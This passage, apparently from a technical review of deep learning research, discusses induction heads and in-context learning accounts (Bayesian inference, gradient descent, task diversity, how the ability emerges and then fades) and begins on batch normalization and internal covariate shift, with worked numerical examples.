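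This law rests on strong assumptions. In the proof, the items and labels are all perfectly distinct, and the final item always comes from the last pair. Muşat and colleagues confirmed the timing in simulations, but only for the model with three trainable quantities. The models in Olsson and colleagues' 2022 study can't be used to test the law because they all had the same context window. Ordinary text contains many repeated words and predictable phrases, so its length in tokens may not play the same role as N. Muşat and colleagues suggest that the timing depends on an effective length, which would be shorter when related items appear close together.

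### What the circuit predicts

The induction circuit does well on the first four grades of prediction for the token-loss difference in small models. It accounts for the jump during training and gives a condition for it, since an ordinary one-layer transformer should not show one. It also correctly implies that removing induction heads should reduce the difference. Olsson and colleagues went further and used the circuit to predict that a one-layer model with smeared keys would show the jump, which one-layer models had never shown before.

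The induction-head account mostly does not reach the fifth grade. The circuit does not explain why the token-loss difference settles near 0.4, or why it is so similar in a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The N² law gives relative times for a simplified model, but someone training a language model could not use it to calculate when induction heads will form.

In larger models, the circuit's predictions are good when a pattern repeats, as ablations in Qwen models confirm, but less complete when the model must use the context to choose between several continuations. The 2022 hypothesis, if extended to few-shot tasks, implies that removing induction heads should destroy most of the model's ability to do them, but this prediction largely fails in models above a billion parameters. It is still unclear whether induction heads cause most of the token-loss difference in these models,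 because Yin and Steinhardt compared the effects of the two kinds of head but did not measure how much of the total difference each kind causes.

Function vectors let researchers make better predictions about few-shot tasks, because they can add one to a model's activations and expect the model to perform a particular task. But extracting the vector requires working examples of the task, so researchers cannot use it to predict which new tasks a model will learn from its prompt. Predicting this would require an account of how the model gets from the examples to the task. Some researchers have tried to give one by comparing in-context learning to gradient descent or Bayesian inference.

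## In-context learning as an implicit learning algorithm

A prompt with examples is a small training set, so researchers can study what rule a model uses to get from the examples to its answer, regardless of which attention heads implement it. One account is that the model identifies which task from its training the examples belong to. Another is that it fits a new function to the examples while processing the prompt, much as a training algorithm would.

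### Inferring the task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains in-context learning as an inference that models learn to make by predicting ordinary text. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to infer what kind of document it is. In a short biography, for example, a nationality often follows a name. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was" is not a biography, but the model can use the same inference to predict "Polish".

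Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and multiplies it by how probable that hypothesis makes the evidence. Xie and colleagues call the hypotheses concepts, and the model's prediction is an average over them:

p(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Suppose a model considers only two concepts, "name, then occupation" and "name, then nationality", and that before any examples the first is nine times as probable as the second. If each example is ten times as probable under the second concept as under the first, the odds in favor of the second are 10 to 9 after one example and about 111 to 1 after three.

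However, prompts differ from training text. Documents rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and the jump may be less likely under one concept than under the other. If it is four times less likely under "nationality", each further example raises the odds by a factor of only 2.5. If it is 20 times less likely, further examples favor the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues proved that if each example carries more information about the concept than the mismatch can remove, the prediction becomes as good as possible with enough examples.

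They also trained small models on artificial text with hidden concepts. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, learned in context, and they did better with more examples and longer ones. Larger models did better even when their training loss was the same, which the theory does not explain because it covers only the training data.

The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that the prompt's task is one of the concepts in that distribution. It therefore does not cover tasks outside the distribution.

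### Fitting a new function

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers from scratch on number problems instead of text. Each prompt contained example inputs with 20 features each, labeled by a linear function with randomly chosen weights, and the model had to predict the label of one more input. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the model's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, close to that of least squares, the best possible method.

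The model saw 32 million weight vectors in training, but looking up the best of them would have given an error of about 0.2. A second model, trained on only 10,000 weight vectors, did about as well as the first, although the best of its vectors would have given an error of about 0.5. The models must therefore have learned a procedure for finding the weights. Similar models learned to fit small neural networks and decision trees from examples in the prompt.

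These results show what transformers can learn to do, but not how they do it. In the same year, two other teams proposed that transformers run a standard learning algorithm, such as gradient descent, inside the network while all its parameters stay fixed.

### Gradient descent as attention

We can fit the model y = wx to the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), where the first number is the input and the second is the label. We use gradient descent, starting at w = 0 with step size 0.2, and then predict the label for the input 3.

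1. The loss is ½(w − 2)² + ½(2w − 4)². Its slope at w = 0 is −(1×2 + 2×4) = −10.
2. One step changes the weight from 0 to 0.2 × 10 = 2.
3. The prediction is 2 × 3 = 6.

An attention head can get the same answer without computing a weight. Let the query be 3, let the keys be the inputs 1 and 2, and let the head copy the labels 2 and 4. The query matches the keys with strengths 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6. If the head multiplies each label by its strength, adds the results and scales the total by 0.2, its output is

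0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6

Gradient descent multiplies the inputs by the labels and then by the query. Attention does these multiplications in the opposite order. The order doesn't change the result, so the two methods agree for any examples and any query.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved the general version, with many features and any starting weights. (They average the loss over the examples, so the step size of 0.2 here is 0.4 in their formula.) The construction makes several assumptions:

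- The attention is linear, which means that it omits the softmax that normally makes a head's attention weights add up to 1.
- Each token contains both an input and its label.
- The step size is built into the network's parameters, so it cannot adapt to the prompt.

The last assumption leads to predictions that are easy to calculate. If we double the inputs and labels to get (2, 4) and (4, 8), the correct weight is still 2, but one step of size 0.2 gives a weight of 8. If the prompt lists the original two examples twice, the same step gives a weight of 4.

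### What trained models do

A transformer can be constructed to run gradient descent, but training may not produce one that does. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems with ten features and ten examples. After a simple rescaling, its parameters matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of parameters left the loss unchanged. On inputs larger than those in training, the errors of the trained layer and gradient descent rose steeply and together. This is much stronger evidence that the layer had learned gradient descent than equal accuracy on familiar problems, because a layer using another good method would not be expected to fail in the same way.

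*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a theoretical reason for the match by proving that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one step of gradient descent. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a related proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best layer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses different step sizes in different directions.

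Deeper networks did better than ordinary gradient descent run for one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant, GD++, that also transforms the inputs at each step. Matching a five-layer network required tuning ten additional numbers. The match was worse when the networks used softmax attention and other standard components.

They also gave a network inputs and labels as separate tokens, as in ordinary prompts. Its first layer learned to combine neighboring tokens by copying, and its second layer then performed about as well as one step of gradient descent. The copying resembles the first half of an induction circuit, so the two mechanisms may share this step.

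*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared larger transformers with several textbook methods. On problems with eight features and no noise, a 16-layer model closely matched least squares. With fewer than eight examples, its predictions agreed with the minimum-norm solution.

When they added noise to the labels, the model behaved like ridge regression. The best-fitting penalty was always

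noise variance / variance of the true weights

which is also the penalty that Bayesian inference prescribes when the weights come from a bell curve around zero. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), with both variances equal to 1, the weight is 10/(5 + 1) = 1.67 and the prediction for the input 3 is 5. As the noise in its training problems increased, the model relied less on the examples, by the amount the formula requires.

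The closest-matching algorithm also depended on depth. One step of gradient descent matched one-layer models best, though not well. Ridge regression best matched models with two to four layers, and least squares best matched those with eight or more. The claim that "transformers learn in context by gradient descent" is therefore too general, even for linear regression.

Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to read quantities from a model's internal state. The sum of inputs times labels, which is 10 in the example, became readable around layer 7, and the fitted weights around layer 12. Both gradient descent and ridge regression need that sum to compute the weights, so this order is consistent with either algorithm. The probes show only that the information is present, and showing that the model uses it would require an ablation.

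### How many tasks a model must see

Ridge regression is Bayesian inference with a prior that covers every possible weight vector. A model trained on a limited set of tasks could do better on those tasks with a prior that covers only them. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested which prior such a model uses.

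Suppose a model has trained only on tasks with weights 1 and 4, and again receives (1, 2) and (2, 4). With a noise variance of 1, the methods give these results:

| method | weight | prediction for input 3 |
|---|---|---|
| one gradient step of size 0.2 | 2 | 6 |
| ridge regression | 1.67 | 5 |
| Bayesian average over the two training tasks | 1.00 | 3.0 |

Weight 1 fits the examples better than weight 4, so the Bayesian average is almost 1. More examples of the same kind would move it even closer to this wrong weight, while ridge regression would get closer to 2.

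Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on regression problems with eight features, using from a few tasks to about a million. With up to about 64 tasks, the models behaved like the Bayesian average over their training tasks and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, their predictions moved toward those of ridge regression.

They then gave the models more training problems from the same tasks. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, this strengthened the models' bias toward the training tasks, as one would expect. But with more than about 33,000, it made the models more like ridge regression, even though they could have reached a lower training loss. In a smaller model, the threshold was between about 2,000 and 4,000 tasks.

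Weight decay lowered the threshold, and making the small model wider or deeper raised it. The threshold also grew roughly in proportion to the number of features, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover all possible weight vectors grows exponentially, so the models were evidently not just interpolating between memorized tasks. Raventós and colleagues concluded that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning.

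This limits Xie and colleagues' account but doesn't contradict their theorem, which applies only when the prompt's task is among those in training. The threshold is hard to use for language models because nobody knows how to count the tasks in a large collection of text.

### Predicting the strategy

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict which of the two priors a model would adopt. They call the Bayesian average over the training tasks the memorizing predictor, and the version that covers all possible tasks the generalizing predictor. They treat a model's output as a weighted mixture of the two, with weights that depend on training:

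log-odds of memorizing = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is how much more complex that predictor is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated ΔK by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs and raising the compressed sizes to a power β. The memorizing predictor has to store every task, so ΔK grows with the number of tasks.

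Early in training, ΔK dominates and the model generalizes. Later, the advantage in loss can outweigh ΔK. For example, if α = 0.5, γΔL = 0.1 and ΔK = 20, the two predictors have equal weight after 40,000 steps. Doubling ΔK raises the number of steps to 160,000.

The researchers fitted only α, β and γ on some combinations of training length and number of tasks, then predicted the model's outputs for other combinations. They did this for linear regression, classification and guessing the next ball drawn from an urn. Averaged across models of different sizes, the formula accounted for 97% of the variance in the regression outputs. As the formula implies, the switch to memorizing was abrupt, and the amount of training before it grew faster than the number of tasks. The last two switches they observed came later than predicted.

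Raventós and colleagues reported that models trained on enough tasks only become more like ridge regression as training continues. Wurgaft and colleagues instead predict an eventual shift toward memorizing, and they observed one in the urn task even with many tasks. The question remains open for regression, where Raventós and colleagues saw no such shift in runs of two million steps. Under the formula, the shift can take arbitrarily long when the two predictors give similar answers, so a run without one is only weak evidence against the prediction.

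Within these artificial settings, the formula meets the fifth grade of prediction because it predicts the size and timing of an effect in new training runs. Each new type of problem requires refitting the three numbers. The formula also requires knowing both candidate predictors beforehand, which is possible for urns but not yet for ordinary language.

### Random and flipped labels

Researchers can test language models more directly by putting wrong answers in the prompt. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that replacing the labels in the examples with random ones hardly reduced accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The set of possible labels, the kind of input text and the format mattered much more.

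This is hard to explain if the model learns the task from scratch by gradient descent, because in the construction with a starting weight of zero, reversing the sign of every label reverses the prediction, and choosing the signs at random gives an average prediction of zero. It is easier to explain if the examples mainly help the model recognize a task it already knows.

The labels on the examples in a prompt can affect a model's predictions. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes experiments that flipped these labels consistently, so that "positive" meant negative and vice versa. The scoring used the original labels, so a lower score meant that the model was following the prompt. In many model families, flipping more labels lowered the scores of large models but not of small ones. The original GPT-3 models mostly did not show this trend, probably because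 even the large ones scored close to chance on many tasks. On one dataset, the small models followed the flipped labels too.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) takes a middle position. In its tests of LLaMa and Falcon models, flipping the labels usually made performance significantly worse.

A Bayesian calculation can account for both kinds of result. Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 that "positive" has its usual meaning, and each flipped example favors the reversed meaning by 3 to 1. With random labels, about half the examples favor each meaning, so they cancel out and the usual meaning remains more probable. With consistently flipped labels, the evidence adds up, and the reversed meaning becomes more probable at the seventh example. This calculation does not explain why larger models follow flipped labels more readily.

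### Do language models run gradient descent?

The experiments supporting the idea that in-context learning works by gradient descent used transformers trained specifically to solve regression problems from examples. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that language models are trained on ordinary text, and that a transformer's ability to implement gradient descent is no evidence that such training leads it to do so.

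They point out that in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the matrices that compute queries and keys would be zero in a model as large as LLaMA-7B, whereas the actual matrices have far fewer entries close to zero. This objection is weaker than it looks, because von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of the matrices need to match the construction. Many sets of matrices without zeros have the same products.

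The order of the examples is a more serious problem. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples adds up their contributions, so their order cannot affect the result, but language models often answer differently when the same examples are reordered. Order would matter if the model updated its solution after each example, as in Akyürek and colleagues' construction. Shen and colleagues tested this kind of gradient descent too, and LLaMA-7B was still considerably more sensitive to order.

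They also compared in-context learning directly with gradient descent by giving LLaMA-7B up to eight examples in a prompt, then separately training its parameters on the same examples. The model usually did better with the prompt. Switching between the two methods also changed its ten most probable next words more than reordering the examples in the prompt did. On a news classification task, gradient descent on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and gradient descent on 512 gave 69%.

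This is good evidence against the claim by Dai and colleagues (2023) that in-context learning amounts to fine-tuning the whole model. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent on a small model hidden in the network's activations, as the 2022 constructions describe. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by training one part of a single layer, but acknowledge that they could not search every possible part. They also concede that equivalence for every model and task may be too strong a hypothesis. Von Oswald and colleagues had expected their result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

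### When "Bayesian" is only a label

Raventós and colleagues call a model that matches ridge regression "non-Bayesian" because it does not use the prior given by its training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues call the same behavior Bayesian because it is optimal under a broader prior and a preference for simplicity. The two groups agree about what the model does, and calling it "Bayesian" adds no prediction until someone specifies the prior.

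The label-flipping results show the same problem. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) interprets language models' ability to adapt to flipped or meaningless labels as consistent with Bayesian learning. But a model that ignored the flipped labels would also be consistent with Bayesian learning, given a strong enough prior. With prior odds of a million to one in the earlier example, the change would come at the thirteenth example instead of the seventh. A researcher who chooses the prior after seeing the result can explain either outcome.

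Some tests of Bayesian behavior apply whatever the prior is. Suppose a coin has come up heads in two of three tosses. A Bayesian who began by treating every bias as equally likely gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the next toss. Another head would raise this to 0.667 and a tail would lower it to 0.5, so the expected value after the next toss is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, which equals the current probability. This is the martingale property, and it must hold for any prior when the order of the data carries no information. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a study from the same year that found violations in language models and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian. The claim that it is approximately Bayesian could still be defended, but only by specifying how large the errors may be.

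"Gradient descent" is just as vague a description without a specified loss function, starting point, step size and number of steps. For one layer of linear attention, von Oswald and colleagues specified all of these and correctly predicted how the trained layer would fail. For deeper networks, they had to change the algorithm and tune it to each layer, so the good fit is less informative. No one has given a comparable specification for a language model that translates "bread" into French.

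The two accounts can be true of the same model. Ridge regression gives the Bayesian answer for linear problems with noise, and gradient descent with weight decay reaches that answer if it runs long enough. The Bayesian account then specifies the answer, and the gradient descent account specifies a way of computing it. Knowing the answer lets researchers predict what happens when they change the noise or the training tasks. To predict the effect of removing a layer, they also need to know the computation.

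According to *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2026) compared small transformers' predictions with exact Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks they call "Bayesian wind tunnels". The comparison shows that a trained model can approximate Bayesian predictions, but not that training itself is Bayesian inference over the network's parameters. A stricter test for a large language model would be to estimate its prior from one set of prompts, then use it to predict how many flipped examples would change the model's answers in another set.

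## In-context learning: how training data make it appear and fade

The number of tasks in the training data affects how a model uses the examples in its prompt, and the training data also determine whether it uses them at all. A language model has seen so many sentences about Paris that it can name the capital of France from its parameters, which researchers call in-weights learning. But it can learn the name of a dog in a new story only from the prompt. When the parameters and the prompt would both give the right answer, a model may come to rely on one and neglect the other.

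### Images and labels

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) built a task that a network can solve from memory or from context. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A transformer received eight images, each followed by its label, and then had to label a ninth. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels. In some sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could copy its label instead. Another character also appeared three times in these sequences, so repeating the most common label would not work.

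Chan and colleagues call these sequences bursty. Words in ordinary text also come in bursts. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives the example of the word "burstiness", which appears several times in that paper but not in most others.

Two tests showed which strategy a network had learned. The in-context test used new characters and gave them the labels 0 and 1 at random, so only the prompt contained the answer. The in-weights test used familiar characters with their usual labels, but the ninth character was not among the first eight, so the network had to recall its label from training.

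As the share of bursty sequences rose, networks got better at the in-context test and worse at the in-weights test. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, had the same effect. In-context learning needed both bursts and many rare characters.

Chan and colleagues had expected these two properties to matter because language has both. They were surprised that networks learned more from context when the training data had 20 different drawings of each character instead of a single image. The variation made the whole task harder, but it hindered memorization more than in-context learning. Giving each character several possible labels, as a word can have several meanings, also favored in-context learning.

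Recurrent networks of the same size, including LSTMs, never did better than chance on the in-context test. Since LSTMs did learn in context when trained on Xie and colleagues' artificial text, this failure may be specific to the image task.

### How both strategies can survive

In these experiments all characters were equally common, and no network did well on both tests. Words are not equally common. Their frequencies roughly follow a Zipfian distribution, in which

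frequency of the item with rank x ∝ 1/x^a

When the exponent a is 1, the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, and the tenth is a tenth as frequent. With 12,800 characters, the ten most common then make up about 29% of the data, compared with less than 0.1% if all were equally common.

At an exponent of 1, networks memorized the ten most common characters but never the rare ones, and they still learned new characters from context. Steeper distributions removed in-context learning. With an exponent of 3, three characters make up 97% of the data. Natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and caution that the best value may depend on how the network is trained.

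### A race, and a sudden jump

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced these effects using random vectors instead of images and a much smaller network, with two attention heads in successive layers followed by a classifier. He suggests that memorization and in-context learning compete to reduce the training loss. Once either one brings it close to zero, little loss remains to drive learning of the other. More classes and more variation within each class slow memorization, while more copies of the right item in the context speed up in-context learning.

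This also explains the Zipfian result. The network soon memorizes the common classes, but the rare ones keep the loss high until it learns to use the context. If the distribution is too steep, rare classes contribute too little to the loss to have this effect. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) similarly attributes the outcome to differences in learning speed.

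In-context learning appeared abruptly in Reddy's network. Each context contained eight of the 32 possible labels. The network first slowly learned to guess one of those eight, which raised its accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. Then an induction circuit formed and accuracy jumped to 100%. When Reddy replaced the attention layers with a version that had only two adjustable numbers, one for each attention step of the circuit, accuracy still jumped and the data had the same effects.

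He then derived an approximate formula for the loss. Its three quantities all start at zero and give the strength of each step: p for marking the labels, m for matching the final item to a mark, and r for the classifier's output. For eight items and 32 labels, the formula is

loss = ln(1 + 7e^(−u) + 24e^(−v))

u = r(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 16)

v = r·e^y/(e^y + 16)

y = m·e^p/(e^p + 8)

The 7 stands for the wrong labels in the context and the 24 for the labels outside it. The logit of the right answer exceeds theirs by u and v respectively. A few values show how the three quantities depend on each other:

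| r | m | p | loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.47 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.06 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 3.06 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 2.68 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.005 |

At the start, only raising r can lower the loss, because it helps rule out the 24 labels that are not in the context. Raising m at first helps in proportion to r, and raising p helps in proportion to r times m. As r slowly grows, it therefore becomes useful to raise m and then p, and the loss suddenly drops. Muşat and colleagues later derived the same order for their simplified transformer.

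If there are only eight possible labels and all of them appear in every context, the 24 in the formula becomes 0. Raising r then brings no benefit at the start, so the network has no easy first step. The formula therefore implies that having so few labels should make in-context learning slow or prevent it. In the reduced network, only two of six runs learned in context. Reddy then tested the full network, which learned in context reliably when there were more labels than places in the context, but not when the numbers were equal.

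### Fading with further training

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained for up to 50 million. They made every training sequence bursty, so copying from the context always gave the right answer. In-context learning still disappeared after emerging, while in-weights learning slowly improved. The training loss kept falling throughout, so monitoring it would not have revealed that in-context learning was disappearing.

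The researchers varied the data and the network to see what affected the peak in in-context accuracy and the decline after it:

| change | peak | decline |
|---|---|---|
| more classes | higher | slower |
| more images per class (10 to 20) | higher | faster |
| wider network | higher | slower |
| deeper network | no clear trend | about the same |
| Zipf exponent of 1 instead of 0 | much later | slow |
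| Zipf exponent of 2 | no in-context learning | – |

In-context learning also faded in models trained on groups of word vectors from LLaMA language models instead of images, so the effect is not specific to images.

Singh and colleagues noticed that fading is the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one. Weight decay encourages grokking, so they tried a similar penalty. A moderate penalty prevented fading for as long as they trained, but left the network with little or no in-weights learning. With a stronger penalty, fading returned.

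They infer that the in-context circuit has a smaller parameter norm than the in-weights one. This is hard to reconcile with Varma and colleagues' conjecture that circuit efficiency explains fading. If the network were switching to a circuit with a smaller parameter norm, penalizing the norm should have made it switch sooner.

Applying the penalty to only the MLPs or only the image encoder also reduced fading, but applying it to only the attention layers did not. This fits the idea that memorized labels are stored in the MLPs and compete with the in-context circuit. Singh and colleagues suggest that memorization eventually replaces in-context learning because attention never matches two items perfectly, so relying on memory can give a slightly lower loss.

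Reddy saw no fading in his small network and suspected that fading occurs in larger networks because they slowly memorize a finite training set. Network size cannot be the whole reason, because fading later appeared in a transformer with only two attention layers and no MLPs.

### Competition and cooperation

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which each sequence had two labeled images followed by a third to label. The researchers found that the strategy that replaced in-context learning still used the context.

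Suppose character X always had label 24 in training, and Y had label 25. A test prompt swaps the two labels and then shows X. Early in training, the networks that Singh and colleagues studied answered 25, using the label in the context. Later they answered 24, the label learned in training. But when that label was missing from the prompt, they did little better than chance. The networks had learned which label belonged to X, but could produce it only by copying it from the prompt. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

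The second layer did much the same job in both strategies, finding a label in the prompt and copying it. The first layer's heads changed, attending initially to the previous token and later to the current token. To check this, the researchers combined the second layer from the end of training with first layers saved at earlier points. After the initial plateau, the combined networks behaved like the originals at each point, reproducing the rise and fall of in-context learning.

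The two strategies therefore compete for the first layer but share the second. Because they share it, the memory strategy can help in-context learning form. When Singh and colleagues reshuffled the labels for every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, networks learned very slowly. But they learned quickly when given a fixed second layer from a network that had finished switching to the memory strategy.

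That second layer might have kept traces of an earlier in-context phase, so the researchers repeated the experiment with second layers from a network whose training data had never allowed in-context learning. These layers helped only if they were taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training. Once a network had fully learned the memory strategy, switching it to bursty data did not produce in-context learning.

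They summarized the account in a small mathematical model:

loss = (context error + μ) × memory error + competition penalty

Reducing either error lowers the product, but if μ is greater than zero, only removing the memory error brings it to zero. With μ = 0.1 and both errors starting at 1, perfect in-context learning cuts the product from 1.1 to 0.1. Because 0.1 remains, training keeps moving the network toward the memory strategy, and the penalty on having both strategies then removes in-context learning. If μ is zero, the network keeps whichever strategy it learns faster.

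In simulations of this model, the memory strategy briefly got worse while in-context learning was forming. Singh and colleagues then rechecked their transformer's loss curves and found a similar dip they had missed. This is a small example of the fourth grade of prediction, although they do not fully understand what causes the dip.

In-context learning has a handicap because it must match two different drawings of the same character. Under the model, removing this handicap should bring μ close to zero and stop the fading. The researchers made the drawing in the context identical to the one the network had to label, while still using all 20 drawings of each character across the training set. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network. It also persisted in a 12-layer network, but this is weaker evidence because even without the change, the ability had not fully faded by the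 end of the 12-layer run.

This result refines the earlier finding that variation helps. Variation makes memorization harder when the drawings differ across the training set, but it also makes copying harder when they differ within a sequence.

### Ordinary text

In these small networks, changes to the data created, delayed, prolonged or removed in-context learning. Researchers used the last two mechanisms to correctly predict the effect of a new change. Language models trained on ordinary text are harder to test, because researchers cannot cleanly separate what a model has memorized from what it takes from the prompt.

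Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on a billion tokens of English web text, selected to vary how many passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition led to stronger induction heads but did not clearly change when they formed. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. This supports the idea that repetition matters in real text, though the result concerns induction heads, not the ability to learn a task from examples.

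Another experiment used text generated from real word-pair statistics and varied two things: how often a token A recurred after an earlier "A B", and how often B followed it again. Both had to be high enough for induction heads to form. According to the fitted formula, if 10% of tokens are such recurrences, B must follow about 37% of the time. If only 1% are, B must follow about 89% of the time. With fully artificial data, a Zipfian distribution made a difference only near this boundary.

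Aoyama and colleagues also fitted a formula for when induction heads appear:

training tokens needed ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of sequences in each training step and C is their length in tokens. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The formula can be applied before training, so it comes close to the fifth grade of prediction. But it is a fit to completed runs, with no mechanism to explain its exponents.

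It also shows why results from small tasks may not carry over directly. Muşat and colleagues found that longer contexts delay induction heads, but in these language models the heads formed in fewer training steps when contexts were longer. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer passage of real text provides more tokens per step and more repeated pairs, which can outweigh the difficulty of searching through it.

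Evidence on few-shot learning is less clear. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) reports that burstier training sequences often led to more accurate in-context learning. However, one way of preparing the text gave significantly better results than another with the same measured burstiness, so burstiness alone does not determine accuracy. *Contrast Matters* (2026) fine-tuned models on real language tasks and found that the examples in a context must also differ from each other, or models may copy labels indiscriminately. Chan and colleagues had added a second repeated character to their sequences to avoid a similar problem.

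None of these studies predicts when a language model's few-shot ability will appear or fade. In 2023, Singh and colleagues noted that nobody had documented fading in a large language model, and suggested that the many rare words in language may delay it. The token-loss difference in Olsson and colleagues' models did not decline late in training, and neither did few-shot accuracy in Yin and Steinhardt's models. Fading may also be harder to find in language models because their training data repeat less. In a run of 50 million steps on 32,000 images, a network labels each image more than 1,500 times on average, whereas a language model usually sees most of its text only once. Fading is therefore more likely to show up in small language models trained for many passes over the same text. Researchers could look for it there by testing few-shot accuracy with unfamiliar labels throughout training.

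## Internal covariate shift and emergent abilities

Unlike "double descent" and "grokking", "internal covariate shift" named a supposed cause of something, the success of batch normalization, and for several years there was little evidence for that explanation. "Emergent abilities" refers to jumps in performance as language models get larger, and researchers disagree about whether the jumps come from the models or from the metrics used to score them.

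### Batch normalization

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a way to train deep networks much faster. An optimizer usually works on a mini-batch, a small group of training examples, at each step. Batch normalization takes the values of one unit across the mini-batch and rescales them:

output = γ × (value − mean)/(standard deviation) + β

The mean and standard deviation come from the mini-batch, while γ and β are parameters that the network learns.

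Suppose a unit has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four examples. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is about 2.24, so the normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If an update to earlier layers doubles every value and adds 10, the unit has the values 14, 18, 22 and 26, but the normalized values stay the same. After training, the network uses fixed averages from the training data, so its output for one example does not depend on the others in the batch.

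The optimizer has to take the normalization into account. Ioffe and Szegedy describe a layer that adds a learned constant b to its input and then subtracts the mean. An optimizer that ignores the subtraction may keep raising b to lower the loss. The subtraction cancels every increase, so b grows without limit while the loss stays the same. Their early models diverged in a similar way, which is why they made normalization part of the network.

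With batch normalization, a leading image classifier reached its previous accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that each layer normally has to keep readjusting during training, because its inputs come from earlier layers and their distribution changes whenever those layers' parameters change. They named this change internal covariate shift and argued that reducing it speeds up training. They also argued that units with an S-shaped response almost stop learning if their inputs drift toward large values, because these units hardly react to changes in very large inputs.

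The explanation proposes a mechanism in which normalization makes inputs steadier, which speeds up training. But the 14-fold speedup is evidence only that normalization speeds up training, because it would be just as large if steadier inputs had nothing to do with it.

### From speculation to accepted fact

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) used internal covariate shift as an example of speculation that readers mistake for an established explanation. Ioffe and Szegedy never specified how to measure the change in a distribution, so their claim was too vague to be clearly true or false. A later paper nevertheless described it as "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to optimize.

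Lipton and Steinhardt also object to the borrowed term. In statistics, covariate shift means that the inputs change while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on sharp images of digits may later receive blurry ones, but a blurry 3 is still a 3. Hidden layers need not meet this condition, because after an update to the earlier layers, the values that used to represent a 3 might represent an 8.

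The phrase "internal covariate shift" became a symbol of vague explanation in deep learning. Ali Rahimi used it in a 2017 speech that compared the field to alchemy, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). The textbook argues that the phrase deserves no more criticism than thousands of equally vague claims that researchers publish every year, and Lipton and Steinhardt list some of their own papers among those they criticize. This is a reasonable defense of Ioffe and Szegedy, but it is not evidence that their explanation is true.

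### Putting the shift back

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalization helps training by reducing internal covariate shift. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization, with it, and with it plus random noise added after each normalization layer. The noise had a nonzero mean and its distribution changed at every training step, so each layer's inputs kept shifting.

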